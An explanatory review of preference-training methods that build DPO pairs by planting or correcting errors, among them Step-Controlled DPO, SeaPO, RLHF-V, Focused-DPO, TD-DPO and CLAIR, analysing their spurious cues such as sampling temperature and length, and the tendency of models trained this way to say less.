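Step-DPO starts from a wrong answer and needs a judge to find where it went wrong. *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs for mathematics without this judge. It keeps the opening of a correct solution and makes the model fail from there on, so the error must come after the opening. To make the model fail, it raises the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely words.

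### Making a model fail on purpose

The starting model has already learned to imitate worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. It attempts each training problem up to 100 times at temperature 1, stopping once it has produced both a right and a wrong answer. This yields about 13,000 ordinary pairs of independent solutions.

Lu and colleagues then take a correct solution, pick a random step in it, and have the same model continue from there. The temperature is 1.1 for the first new step and rises by 0.05 with each further step, to at most 1.4. It rises gradually because a sudden jump could make the model write garbled strings, which contain no reasoning mistakes to learn from. The model tries again until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. The rejected response is that continuation together with the original steps before it, and the chosen response is the original solution.

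The method treats every step of a solution as correct if the final answer is correct. The researchers checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of their 369 steps, so the opening steps that the correct and corrupted solutions share are nearly always correct.

The loss covers only the text after the point where the two solutions diverge. This changes little, because a shared opening would cancel out of the DPO loss. Step-Controlled DPO differs from Step-DPO mainly in that both continuations run to the end of the solution instead of stopping after one step. Lu and colleagues mix these pairs with ordinary ones, which they include to teach the general form of a solution.

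### The comparison with extra ordinary pairs

Adding the corrupted solutions more than doubles the number of pairs, so an improvement over DPO could come from quantity alone. To check this, the researchers also ran DPO with enough extra ordinary pairs to match the total of about 30,000, a baseline they call "data-equal". The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO, data-equal | Step-Controlled DPO |
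|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, their own version | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

Step-Controlled DPO also beats the data-equal baseline on GSM8K for all four models, and on three Chinese tests that Lu and colleagues ran on the largest model. That makes eleven wins in eleven comparisons, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the comparisons cover only four models.

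The size of the improvement is much less certain. The lead on MATH is 2.0 points for the researchers' own Mistral model, about 100 problems, but only 0.3 for MetaMath, about 15 problems. The biggest lead is 4.4 points on MGSM-zh, a Chinese test, or 11 of its 250 problems. Lu and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost of training. The MathCoder results give some idea of how large the errors might be. Adding ordinary pairs lowered that model's score by 1.8 points, so the new method leads the data-equal baseline by 2.2 points but plain DPO by only 0.4.

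The comparison with the data-equal baseline also doesn't show which feature of the corrupted pairs helped, because the baseline's extra pairs differ from them in two ways. The responses in each extra pair share no opening, and the model wrote both at temperature 1.

### Where the error may begin

In Step-Controlled DPO, the researchers choose the earliest step where an error can begin, but not the step where it actually occurs. Suppose a ten-step solution is cut after step three and the new continuation goes wrong at step seven. The new steps four to six are correct, but DPO still pushes their probability down along with the mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, writing that steps after the cut are "more likely to be erroneous". Cutting near the end confines the error to a step or two, while cutting near the beginning gives a pair not much different from an ordinary preference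 pair.

Random cuts also train some steps more than others. If a cut is equally likely after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step solution, the last step always comes after the cut, the second step does so only one time in nine, and the first step never does. Late steps therefore get the most training from these pairs, regardless of where the model tends to make mistakes.

As with "Sydney", repetition could make up for some of this if the model makes the same kind of mistake after many different cuts. The updates against sound steps should partly cancel, because similar steps also appear in chosen solutions. The paper's only direct evidence on whether this happens is a few pictures.

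### The heat maps

Each picture is a heat map of a flawed solution, shaded by the implicit reward of each token. Lu and colleagues show two in the main text and three in an appendix, each comparing a model trained with their method to one trained with DPO. In one main-text solution, "4 less than a dozen" becomes $4\times(12-4)$ instead of $12-4$. The other tries to find the remainder when $8\cdot 10^{18}+1^{18}$ is divided by 9, but adds the remainders of 8, $10^{18}$ and $1^{18}$ instead of multiplying the first two and adding the third. In both cases, only the Step-Controlled model's map highlights the mistake.

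The captions say that darker tokens have a higher reward, yet the mistakes are shaded dark. A model that had learned to avoid $4\times(12-4)$ should give it a low reward, so the expression should be pale. If the captions are right, the model has become more likely to write the mistake. It is more likely that the captions describe the colour scale the wrong way round, but the paper gives no numbers that would show which reading is correct.

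Even with the scale corrected, five chosen examples can't show how often the method picks out errors. Lu and colleagues could have measured this by marking the errors in a few hundred solutions and counting how often the lowest rewards fell on them. They present the maps as a qualitative evaluation, which is fair, but they need more evidence to conclude that the training gives "a better token-level understanding of reasoning errors".

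### Temperature as a spurious cue

The model wrote the rejected continuations at a higher temperature than the chosen ones, so the two differ in a way unrelated to mathematics. A model gives each candidate token $l$ a logit $u_l$ and samples it with probability proportional to $\exp(u_l/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. For example, if one token has a 90% chance at temperature 1 and 100 others share the remaining 10% equally, the others' combined share rises to 17% at temperature 1.1 and 44% at 1.4. Most of those unlikely tokens might be harmless, such as an odd synonym or an unusual variable name, but they still appear more often in the rejected continuations than in the chosen ones.

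That trace is readable. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) derives the most likely temperature $\hat T$ for a text of $N$ tokens, given the logits behind it. It is the temperature at which the logits of the tokens that actually appear add up to their expected total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} u^{(i)}_{\mathrm{obs}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[u^{(i)}\mid \hat T\big]$$

In Step-Controlled DPO, the reference model is the same model that wrote both continuations, so the loss already depends on these logits. A model can exploit them in a very simple way. Suppose training does nothing except multiply every logit by a number $s$ slightly above 1, which makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. The log-ratio of each token then becomes approximately

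$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\approx (s-1)\big(u_{\mathrm{obs}}-\mathbb E[u\mid T=1]\big)$$

The bracket averages zero for text sampled at temperature 1 and is negative on average for text sampled at a higher temperature, which contains more tokens with low logits. The chosen response therefore gains a positive margin without the model learning anything about errors. With an average shortfall of 0.3 per token (again an invented figure) over 200 tokens, $s=1.1$ and $\beta=0.1$ give a margin of 0.6. This margin shrinks DPO's gradient on the pair by nearly a third, including the part that penalizes the real mistake.

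This shortcut can't by itself explain the better test scores. Lu and colleagues evaluate with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which token is most likely. A less uniform change, such as a general preference for commonplace wording, could. The cue is also less useful because both responses in each ordinary pair were sampled at temperature 1. But about 18,000 of the 30,000 pairs for the researchers' own Mistral model contain the cue.

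The cue could also explain the heat maps. Errors are often unlikely tokens, so a model that only gives lower scores to unlikely tokens would tend to pick out errors too.

Lu and colleagues' data filtering creates another cue. They discard correct solutions that contain strings such as "error" or "apologies", to ensure that no step needed fixing, but they describe no such filter for rejected solutions. Admissions of mistakes can therefore appear only in rejected solutions. A model could learn from this to stop admitting mistakes, which would be bad if people want it to correct itself.

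### Regenerating both sides at the same temperature

The 2024 paper does not test whether temperature acts as a cue. An appendix plots the starting model's accuracy at temperatures from 0 to 1.7. Accuracy is fairly stable up to 1 and then falls, which supports raising the temperature as a way to produce errors, but the plot only covers the model before preference training. In the abstract of the journal version, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as helping a model "avoid" reasoning errors, which fits the evidence better than "understand", the word in the earlier abstract.

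In the missing control, the model would write new continuations for both sides from each cut at the same temperature, and only the final answer would decide which is chosen and which is rejected. If the method still beat data-equal DPO, the difference in temperature could not explain its lead. The control would need more sampling attempts, either to get a wrong answer at temperature 1 or to get a right one at the rising temperature.

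Even then, a small cue would remain. At any given temperature, continuations that happen to contain fewer unlikely tokens probably succeed more often, so the correct ones would still look as if they were sampled at a slightly lower temperature. Matching correct and incorrect continuations on estimated temperature would remove this cue.

One could also test the cue directly by pairing two correct continuations, one sampled at temperature 1 and one with the rising schedule, and labelling the second as worse. These pairs would contain almost no mathematical errors. If training on them raised the model's scores as much as training on the real pairs, learning about errors would be very unlikely to explain the rise.

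### Asking a model to plant the error (SeaPO)

An editor can also write a mistake into a correct answer without changing the sampling temperature. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the model being trained a question, a good response and a description of an error type, and tell it to rewrite the response to include that error. The three types are mistakes of fact or calculation ("correctness"), flawed reasoning ("logic") and invented information ("hallucination").

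The good responses come from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat data. The researchers mainly train with KTO, a method related to DPO that labels each response as good or bad without needing pairs. The original and the rewrite therefore enter the loss separately, and text they share no longer cancels exactly. This choice made little difference to the results, as DPO on the same data averaged 69.4, against 70.2 for KTO.

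The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favors true answers over common falsehoods. The average covers seven scores, including those for coding and general knowledge.

| Planted errors | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| No type named | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Logic | 54.5 | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.1 |
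| Correctness | 54.7 | 69.6 | 57.8 | 68.3 |
| Hallucination | 53.7 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 |
| Equal mix of the three | 56.5 | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 |

Training on UltraFeedback's own rejected responses raised the average only to 65.7, so planted errors clearly helped this model. Naming the error mattered less, since rewrites with no named type account for 4.2 points of the mixture's 5.9-point gain. They also did better on MATH than rewrites with either logic or correctness errors. Their scores are identical to those for "major" errors in a separate experiment on severity, so they evidently contained plenty of mistakes too. Rao and colleagues did not train on rewrites without errors, so one can't tell how much a model learns from the mistakes and how much from the signs of rewriting.

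Some planted errors are nothing like a model's usual mistakes. In one example, a response about the time of Descartes mentions the idea that the world consists of atoms, and the rewrite replaces the atoms with "tiny invisible fairies" and calls the idea fairy theory. The model wrote this itself, but only because a prompt asked for a falsehood, so it isn't on-policy text for the original question. Training on it can make the model even less likely to mention fairies without reducing the errors it actually makes.

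The severity experiment suggests that such obvious errors teach little. Average scores rose from 66.4 with minor errors to 68.5 with major ones, then fell to 64.4, practically the starting score, when the rewrites were almost entirely wrong. A judge told to ignore factual errors rated the writing in those worst rewrites 3.5 out of 10, compared with about 6.9 for UltraFeedback's rejected responses. A model could therefore have rejected them for their poor writing alone.

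Other models benefited less evenly. Llama3-8B's score rose from 36.2 to 55.0 on TruthfulQA but fell by 2.2 points on MATH, 2.9 on GSM8K and 5.6 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. TruthfulQA favours preference-trained models because it compares the probabilities a model gives to ready-made answers, which is close to what preference training optimises. Rao and colleagues report that they did not try safety errors, so planted deception may work differently.

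### Judging a description without the picture

Images allow a stricter test for spurious cues, because one can hide the evidence that the label is supposed to depend on. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced POVID, a dataset well suited to this test. They took 17,000 correct answers about images and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as input, add plausible falsehoods. In one example, the chosen response describes two men in a boat with a television, and the rejected response adds fishing poles. GPT-4V also changed the closing words from "their leisurely activity" to "their relaxing day on the water", an edit unrelated to the falsehood.

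The text alone doesn't show whether the men had fishing poles. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on POVID's text without the images, and it still picked the chosen response in 99.5% of new pairs from the same dataset. A reward model trained with the images scored 100%. It still scored 98.8% when tested without them, so it too had learned to rely on the text.

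This skill did not carry over to other data. The POVID model that could see images scored 60.0% on VLFeedback, which has AI preference labels, and 47.8% on a dataset of human corrections, where guessing would score 50%. A lack of training data does not explain these results, because a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts, less than a fifth as many as POVID's, scored 90.3% on POVID and 67.3% on the human corrections.

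Length was part of the cue, since the chosen response is longer in only 31.5% of POVID's training pairs. But text-only accuracy stayed high after the researchers balanced the lengths. They conclude from individual examples that the planted falsehoods often come with descriptive details the question didn't ask for, and that the models learned to penalize such details. When they slightly changed the two responses in one pair, both kinds of model failed to prefer the right one.

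These are separate reward models, and a model trained on POVID with DPO may behave differently. A reward model that relies heavily on a spurious cue can still be somewhat useful. Using the POVID reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from another model raised scores on two image tests and lowered them on one.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second, text-only reward model alongside the main one. With $\mathcal L$ as the main model's loss on a pair and $\mathcal L_t$ as the text-only model's, each pair gets the weight

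$$\frac{\mathcal L_t}{\mathcal L+\mathcal L_t}$$

Pairs that are easy for the text-only model then get little weight, and pairs that require the image get more. Across the three datasets, average accuracy on data from a different source than the training pairs rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on data from the same source fell by about a point. The researchers note that the second model could represent other cues. For Step-Controlled DPO, it could be a model given only the estimated temperature of each continuation, so that training would give the most weight to pairs whose labels are hardest to predict from temperature.

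## Replacing a false passage inside an answer (RLHF-V)

An editor who plants falsehoods may plant ones that the model would never have written. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by having people correct falsehoods that a model had produced itself. The model, Muffin, answers questions about images and, like other such models, often hallucinated things that were not in the picture.

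Annotators read Muffin's answers to about 1,400 prompts and rewrote only the false passages. Each original answer became the rejected response, and its corrected version became the chosen response. The corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two responses into the behaviour people want, shallow features that happen to go with the label, and random variation in wording. They argue that local corrections leave only the difference in wanted behaviour. Local corrections do mostly remove random variation, but shallow features can remain. Because people wrote all the corrections and Muffin generated all the errors, the label also matches who wrote the changed text. If people often correct by deleting, the chosen response will also regularly contain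 fewer claims.

### Weighting the corrected words

The researchers wanted the corrected passages to count for more than the rest, so they changed how DPO scores a response. Their dense DPO replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac1N\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|$$

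Here $y_u$ is the unchanged text and $y_c$ is the corrected text or, in the rejected response, the false text that the annotator replaced. The weight $\gamma$ is 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps long responses from scoring higher just because they have more tokens.

Suppose Muffin writes "The woman on the bench has a black cat beside her and looks at her phone while she waits." An annotator changes "black cat" to "brown bag". If every word and the full stop each count as one token, the sentence has 18 unchanged tokens and 2 corrected ones, so $N = 18 + 5\cdot 2 = 28$. The two corrected tokens get 10 of the 28 units of weight, or 36%, instead of the 10% they would get in an ordinary average. The differences between the two responses, using invented log-ratios from some point in training, are as follows.

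| Stretch | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Difference with weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, 7 tokens | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected passage, 2 tokens | +0.6 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Ending, 11 tokens | +0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | +1.3 | −1.1 | 2.4 | 8.8 |

The corrected passage accounts for two-thirds of the difference in plain DPO and 91% in dense DPO. Dividing 8.8 by 28 and multiplying by the paper's $\beta$ of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.157.

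Dividing by $N$ has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. The upward and downward pushes on a shared opening cancel only if the false passage and its correction have the same number of tokens, because otherwise the two responses have different values of $N$. Suppose the annotator deletes the claim instead and leaves "The woman on the bench looks at her phone while she waits." The chosen response has 13 tokens, all unchanged, so $N=13$. The rejected response has the same 13 plus 7 deleted ones, so $N=13+35=48$. Each token of the opening gets an upward push of 1/13 and a downward push of 1/48, a net 0.056 upwards. This is more than half as strong as the downward push on each deleted token, which is 5/48, or 0.104. A deletion therefore also trains the model to imitate the surrounding text. A correction that is longer than the error has the opposite effect and pushes the shared opening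 down.

### How much the weighting added

Human judges looked for hallucinations in answers to 146 questions. For each type of hallucination, the table gives the percentage of answers with at least one. The researchers also trained the model on VQAv2, a collection of short human answers to questions about images.

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muffin) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
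| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Corrections, plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Corrections, dense DPO | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The paper's headline result, a 34.8% reduction, is the relative fall in the object column from 33.6% (49 answers) to 21.9% (32 answers). On a separate test of detailed descriptions, the share of responses that invented a common object fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%.

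The corrections clearly helped, but the evidence for weighting them is weak. Of 146 answers, three fewer contained hallucinations of any type with dense DPO than with plain DPO. Dense DPO did better on positions, worse on numbers and no better on objects. Differences this small could easily be chance, though Yu and colleagues conclude that the ablation shows the advantage of dense DPO. VQAv2 training accounts for half of the fall in the last column, but none of the fall in invented objects.

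RLHF-V also compares the corrections with 2,200 preference labels from another project, where people had ranked whole responses. A model trained on only 200 corrected answers hallucinated about as often as one trained on the ranked responses. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' form, though, because the corrected answers were also largely Muffin's own text.

### What a shared ending teaches

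In the bench sentence, the words "beside her and looks at her phone while she waits" follow the mention of a bag in one response and a cat in the other. Plain and dense DPO both train the model to assign these words a higher probability after the bag and a lower probability after the cat.

Whether a woman looks at her phone has little to do with what is beside her, so the two updates partly cancel and what remains is mostly noise. Other endings do depend on the corrected passage. If the sentence continued "which she has filled with apples", training would strengthen a sensible link between the bag and the apples and weaken a strange one between the cat and the apples. This is useful when a model needs to keep a description or an argument consistent.

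The same mechanism can do harm if the annotator misses a consequence of the error. Suppose the original sentence ended "and strokes it while she waits", and the annotator changed only the animal. The chosen response would then describe a woman stroking a bag, and training would make that ending more likely.

Lowering the probability of the text after the false passage might also make retractions more likely. Every rejected response continues after the error as if nothing were wrong, so making that continuation less likely leaves more probability for alternatives. But the pair contains no example of a retraction, so it doesn't teach the model to prefer one over other alternatives.

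Yu and colleagues did not train a model on pairs without the shared ending, so we can't tell from their results whether the ending helps. A later study of computer programs did remove the shared ending, but only from one side of each pair.

### Programs that differ in the middle (Focused-DPO)

*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits programs into an opening, an error-prone middle and an ending. One of its examples asks for a function that turns a string into a valid variable name. The correct program first removes special characters but keeps the spaces, then splits the string into words, capitalises them and joins them. The wrong program differs only in the pattern used in its first step, which removes the spaces too. Its later steps are correct, but they have only one long word to capitalise because the string can no longer be split.

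To find such places without human labels, the researchers have the model write 10 programs and a set of tests for each problem. They then score programs and tests together, with a method inspired by PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages. A program's score rises with the scores of the tests it passes, and a test's score rises with the scores of the programs that pass it. After the ranking settles, the tests that the top program passes serve as the standard of correctness. For every pair of a correct and a wrong program, the researchers match the longest shared opening and ending and treat what lies between as the middle. They keep the pair with the highest value of

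$$\text{score of correct program}-\text{score of wrong program}+\lambda\,(\text{length of opening}+\text{length of ending})$$

so a good pair differs a lot in quality and little in text. This gives 5,000 training pairs.

The model wrote both programs in such a pair from start to finish at the same temperature, and the researchers only selected them for their overlap, so neither is a hybrid response. The pairs therefore have no edit boundaries and no editor's style, which makes them useful for testing whether overlap helps by itself. They can still contain a length cue. In the data for one model, the correct middles average 57 tokens and the wrong ones 43.

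In these pairs, the middle determines whether the program passes. When the model continued from the opening and the correct middle, 90% of its programs passed, compared with 3% when it continued from the wrong middle. Zhang and colleagues justify leaving the ending out of the rejected score by reporting that endings hardly correlate with correctness (a coefficient of 0.08). But the correlation is low partly because they defined the ending as text that a correct and a wrong program share.

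With $m$ for the middle, $e$ for the ending and $\hat r$ for the implicit reward of a stretch of text, the Focused-DPO margin is

$$w\,\big[\hat r(m_w)-\hat r(m_l)\big]+\hat r(e_w)$$

The weight $w$ is 2. The opening cancels, as in plain DPO. The ending appears only with a plus sign, so training makes the ending more likely after the correct middle and does nothing to it after the wrong one.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had already had extensive preference training, but Focused-DPO still raised its share of solved problems from 84.1% to 87.8% on HumanEval+ and from 71.4% to 76.2% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. Its average on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.2% to 33.9%, compared with 31.0% after plain DPO. On the hardest competition problems, the share solved rose from 3.4% to 4.8%, or about four more problems out of 270, which the paper highlights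 as a 43% relative gain. Focused-DPO also improved all four other models on each of these tests.

The ablations allow a comparison that the RLHF-V results don't. The table gives the percentage solved on HumanEval+ and then on MBPP+.

| Weight on the middle | Ending in both scores | Ending left out of rejected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4 / 74.3 (plain DPO) | 87.2 / 74.9 |
| 2 | 86.6 / 74.9 | 87.8 / 76.2 |

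Leaving out the rejected ending helped at both weights, and so did doubling the weight on the middle. The gains were tiny, between one and five problems on tests of 164 and 378 problems, but every comparison showed one. Raising the weight to 5 lowered the scores to 76.8% and 68.8%, below those of the untrained model. A weight of 5 did no harm in RLHF-V, possibly because dense DPO divides by the total weight, while in Focused-DPO a larger weight enlarges the whole margin.

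These results suggest that the ending of a wrong program shouldn't be penalized, but they could also come from imitation. With the rejected ending removed, nothing offsets the training that makes the chosen ending more likely, so the model also learns somewhat to imitate correct code. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run that leaves the ending out of both scores, which would have separated the two effects. They also list Step-DPO as a baseline but treat it as identical to plain DPO. Their version keeps all the text after the opening, whereas Lai and colleagues stopped after one step, so the table is weak evidence about the original method.

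### Learning to say less

When a response mentions a cat that isn't in the image, the simplest correction is to delete the mention. The rejected response then contains a claim that the chosen response lacks. If most pairs differ in this way, a model can raise its margin between chosen and rejected responses by making fewer claims of any kind. Its hallucination rate will fall even if it has become no better at recognizing what is in an image.

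Yu and colleagues don't report how many of their corrections were deletions, or how many objects Muffin named before and after training. After training, its score for informativeness rose from 33.4 to 40.0, but its score for detailed description fell from 79.7 to 75.3. GPT-4V named 2.1 times as many objects per response as the trained model, a difference they attribute mainly to GPT-4V's sharper image input and stronger language model. When they trained their model to imitate 1,200 of GPT-4V's descriptions, it named 1.8 times as many objects as before, and the share of answers with invented objects rose from 21.9% to 45.2%.

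Yu and colleagues also tested whether the corrections had taught the model not to guess from context, for example by assuming that any street has people in it. LLaVA-1.5, another image model, invented common street objects in 20.6% of responses overall and in 28.0% of responses to street scenes. The corrected model did so in 2.3% and 4.6%. Its rate rose by far fewer percentage points, which they take as evidence of a clearer boundary between reasonable and excessive guesses. But its rate also doubled, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by only about a third. For bathrooms, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose and the corrected model's did not. A model that had simply become more reluctant to name objects could also produce some of these numbers.

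*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tests this directly on LLaVA-1.5-7B and four public versions of it that other researchers had trained on preferences to reduce hallucination. Lee adds a constant to the original model's logit for the end-of-text marker so that it stops earlier, and adjusts the constant until the model's captions mention the same share of the objects actually in the images as a trained version's captions do. If stopping early reduces false mentions as much as training did, then training may have done little more than make the model write less.

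For one version, trained on AI feedback, false mentions fell from 14.4% of object mentions to 3.4%. Stopping the original model early lowered them to about 7.6%, which is 61% of the improvement. Across two sets of images, early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the gain for three of the four versions. The fourth, HA-DPO, is closest to the methods here because its rejected responses contain inserted hallucinations. Its gain was small, and Lee found no clear sign that any of it remained once coverage was equal.

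Response length would not have revealed the loss, because the version trained on AI feedback wrote slightly longer captions than the original model (93 words versus 90) but named fewer kinds of object (2.2 versus 3.2). When Lee made three of the trained versions write longer, they recovered at most 9% of the lost coverage on the main test, and about 95% of the added object mentions were repeats.

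Not every dataset with added falsehoods has this effect. Lee left out a model trained on POVID because it had not lost any coverage, though it had also barely reduced hallucination.

Some loss of coverage may be desirable. *CHiP* (2025) describes a DPO method for image models that lowered coverage without shortening the output, and reports from a reading of the responses that the model tended to leave out ambiguous objects. A model that leaves out an object when it can't tell whether it is a cat or a bag has learned something useful. But a lower hallucination rate doesn't show whether the model dropped only doubtful claims or dropped good ones too.

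Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, studied the problem in reinforcement learning. Methods such as GRPO sample several responses to one prompt, score each one and give every token in a response the same credit, so one invented object lowers the credit for all the true statements around it. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO reduced the number of separate facts in a detailed description from 41.6 to 31.7, and a variant called DAPO reduced it to 24.3. The descriptions became more faithful on average, but a score that combines faithfulness with coverage fell below the original model's.

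Their remedy changes both the image labels and how rewards are assigned. They marked 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 images, because ordinary image labels leave many true claims unconfirmed and therefore unrewarded. They then scored each part of a sentence separately. A part gets −1 if it names any absent object, and +1 if it names a new object that is present and no absent ones. It gets −0.1 if it names no recognised object, which discourages filler, and 0 if it only repeats earlier objects. With these rewards, coverage of the labelled objects rose from 50.5% to 69.6%, while the share of false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4%. The model's descriptions also contained about as many facts as before training.

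Long and colleagues' results show that penalising falsehoods without rewarding true claims can teach a model to say less. They don't show that RLHF-V had this effect on Muffin, because the experiments did not test human corrections, and plain DPO on ordinary preference pairs slightly improved the combined score. For corrected responses, the closest equivalent to rewarding true claims would be to have annotators replace a false claim with a true one where possible, or add something true that the model had missed. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related precaution for DPO, which is to use pairs of similar length from the model's own output. Responses with fewer false objects often come from models that say less, so a model trained to prefer them learns to name fewer objects. Using pairs of similar length reduces this effect,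 though Lee's captions show that equal length doesn't guarantee equal coverage.

### Correcting sycophancy and unsafe replies

*TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026; a different team from Step-DPO's) applies local corrections to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or pleasing a user at the expense of accuracy. Its models play a therapist talking with an autistic child. A sycophantic reply agrees or offers praise when the child says that apples are blue, or starts talking about sweets when the child asks for them instead of answering.

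GPT-4.1 first writes a mistaken or evasive answer for the child, and a therapist model replies. If the reply is sycophantic, it becomes the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 corrects it with as few changes as possible to make the chosen one. If the reply is sound, it becomes the chosen response, and GPT-4.1 adds sycophancy to make the rejected one. Because GPT-4.1's edits can appear in either response, their style is a less reliable cue to the label than it would be if every edit were a correction. An expert discarded about 9% of the pairs, leaving 912 for training.

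The loss reweights only the rejected response's score, counting edited tokens double and shared tokens half. On a Qwen model, a human expert judged 87.9% of replies to 182 test conversations free of sycophancy after plain DPO and 92.9% after the weighted version. The weighted version led by about nine points on each of two other models.

Plain DPO also damaged the model's writing. Replies to the test conversations grew from an average of 9.5 tokens to 17.8 and became more repetitive, while replies after weighted training averaged 7.8. The researchers found that both methods changed the probabilities of edited tokens by similar amounts, but plain DPO changed those of shared tokens more. This is the most direct evidence here that shared text can add noise. Weighted training still uses the shared text, however. A shared opening counts fully in the chosen score and half in the rejected one, so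 it no longer cancels out and training makes it more likely. Reducing the weight on shared tokens almost to zero made the results worse, and Lai and colleagues suggest that shared text helps keep the model stable.

The long replies may also come from a length difference in the training data, where chosen responses average 16.3 characters and rejected ones 12.8. Plain DPO could have learned from this to write longer replies. If the end-of-text marker counts as a shared token, halving its weight in the rejected response would produce a net increase in the marker's probability, which would explain why weighted training kept replies short.

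The minimal edits also change more of the text than their name suggests. The two responses in a training pair share only 37% of their text on average, and 26% when the child evades the question. The replies are so short that changing the behaviour often means changing most of the sentence. Plain DPO avoided sycophancy in 84.1% of test replies when the pairs were built without asking for minimal edits, compared with 86.8% for the minimal edits, as judged by GPT-4.1. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on keeping the edits small.

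The child is wrong or evasive in every conversation in this test, so a therapist who never agrees with the child would get a perfect score. This shortcut is comparable to describing fewer objects. A separate test provides some reassurance. Clinicians rated longer simulated conversations for professional conduct, and the weighted model came closest to real therapists. When models were trained and tested on a dataset that requires them to accept correct suggestions as well as reject wrong ones, the weighted loss reached 73.5% accuracy and plain DPO 70.8%, a smaller lead.

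*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model on responses in which each marked harmful passage is followed by a replacement, so the model practises going back and repairing what it has just written. An RLHF-V pair doesn't give this practice, because the error and its correction are in separate responses. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes a method that applies separate safety preferences to a model's reasoning and its final answer, but doesn't correct passages within either. These two methods and the sycophancy study weren't aimed at deception, where finding the false passage may require knowing what the model itself took to be true.

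## Lightly revising a whole answer (CLAIR)

Some faults, such as muddled or dull writing, can run through a whole answer, so an editor has to work through all of it to fix them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made preference pairs from such revisions with a procedure they call CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo then revised each answer in the role of a teacher minimally improving a student's work. Its instructions were to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. The revision was the chosen response in each pair, and Llama's answer was the rejected one.

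In the paper's example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two, then as three a few lines later. The revision changes the two to three. It also adds a percentage and praise for Paris as a culinary capital, and drops a closing question to the user. Only the new count corrects a mistake. The other changes are polish, but DPO can teach the model those too if they recur across the dataset.

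### A control without the shared text

CLAIR's chosen responses come from a stronger model, so training on them might help even if the overlap made no difference. To check this, the researchers built a control dataset called Stronger Preferred, in which GPT-4 Turbo answers each prompt from scratch. They also made ordinary on-policy pairs by sampling two answers from Llama and having GPT-4 Turbo pick the better one.

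The table gives each dataset's overlap as a Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct tokens found in both responses, as a percentage of those found in either. The other columns show the best change in Llama's score, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. APO-zero is an alternative to DPO from the same paper.

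| Pairs | Overlap | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 43.11 | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 39.06 | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24.35 | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

CLAIR beats the control in seven of eight comparisons, which cover four contrastive losses on two versions of the test. A model trained to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers gained 2.45 points on the June version and 5.05 on the August version, so the damage came from contrasting those answers with Llama's rather than from the answers themselves. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between two responses, and that many differences in the control pairs have nothing to do with quality.

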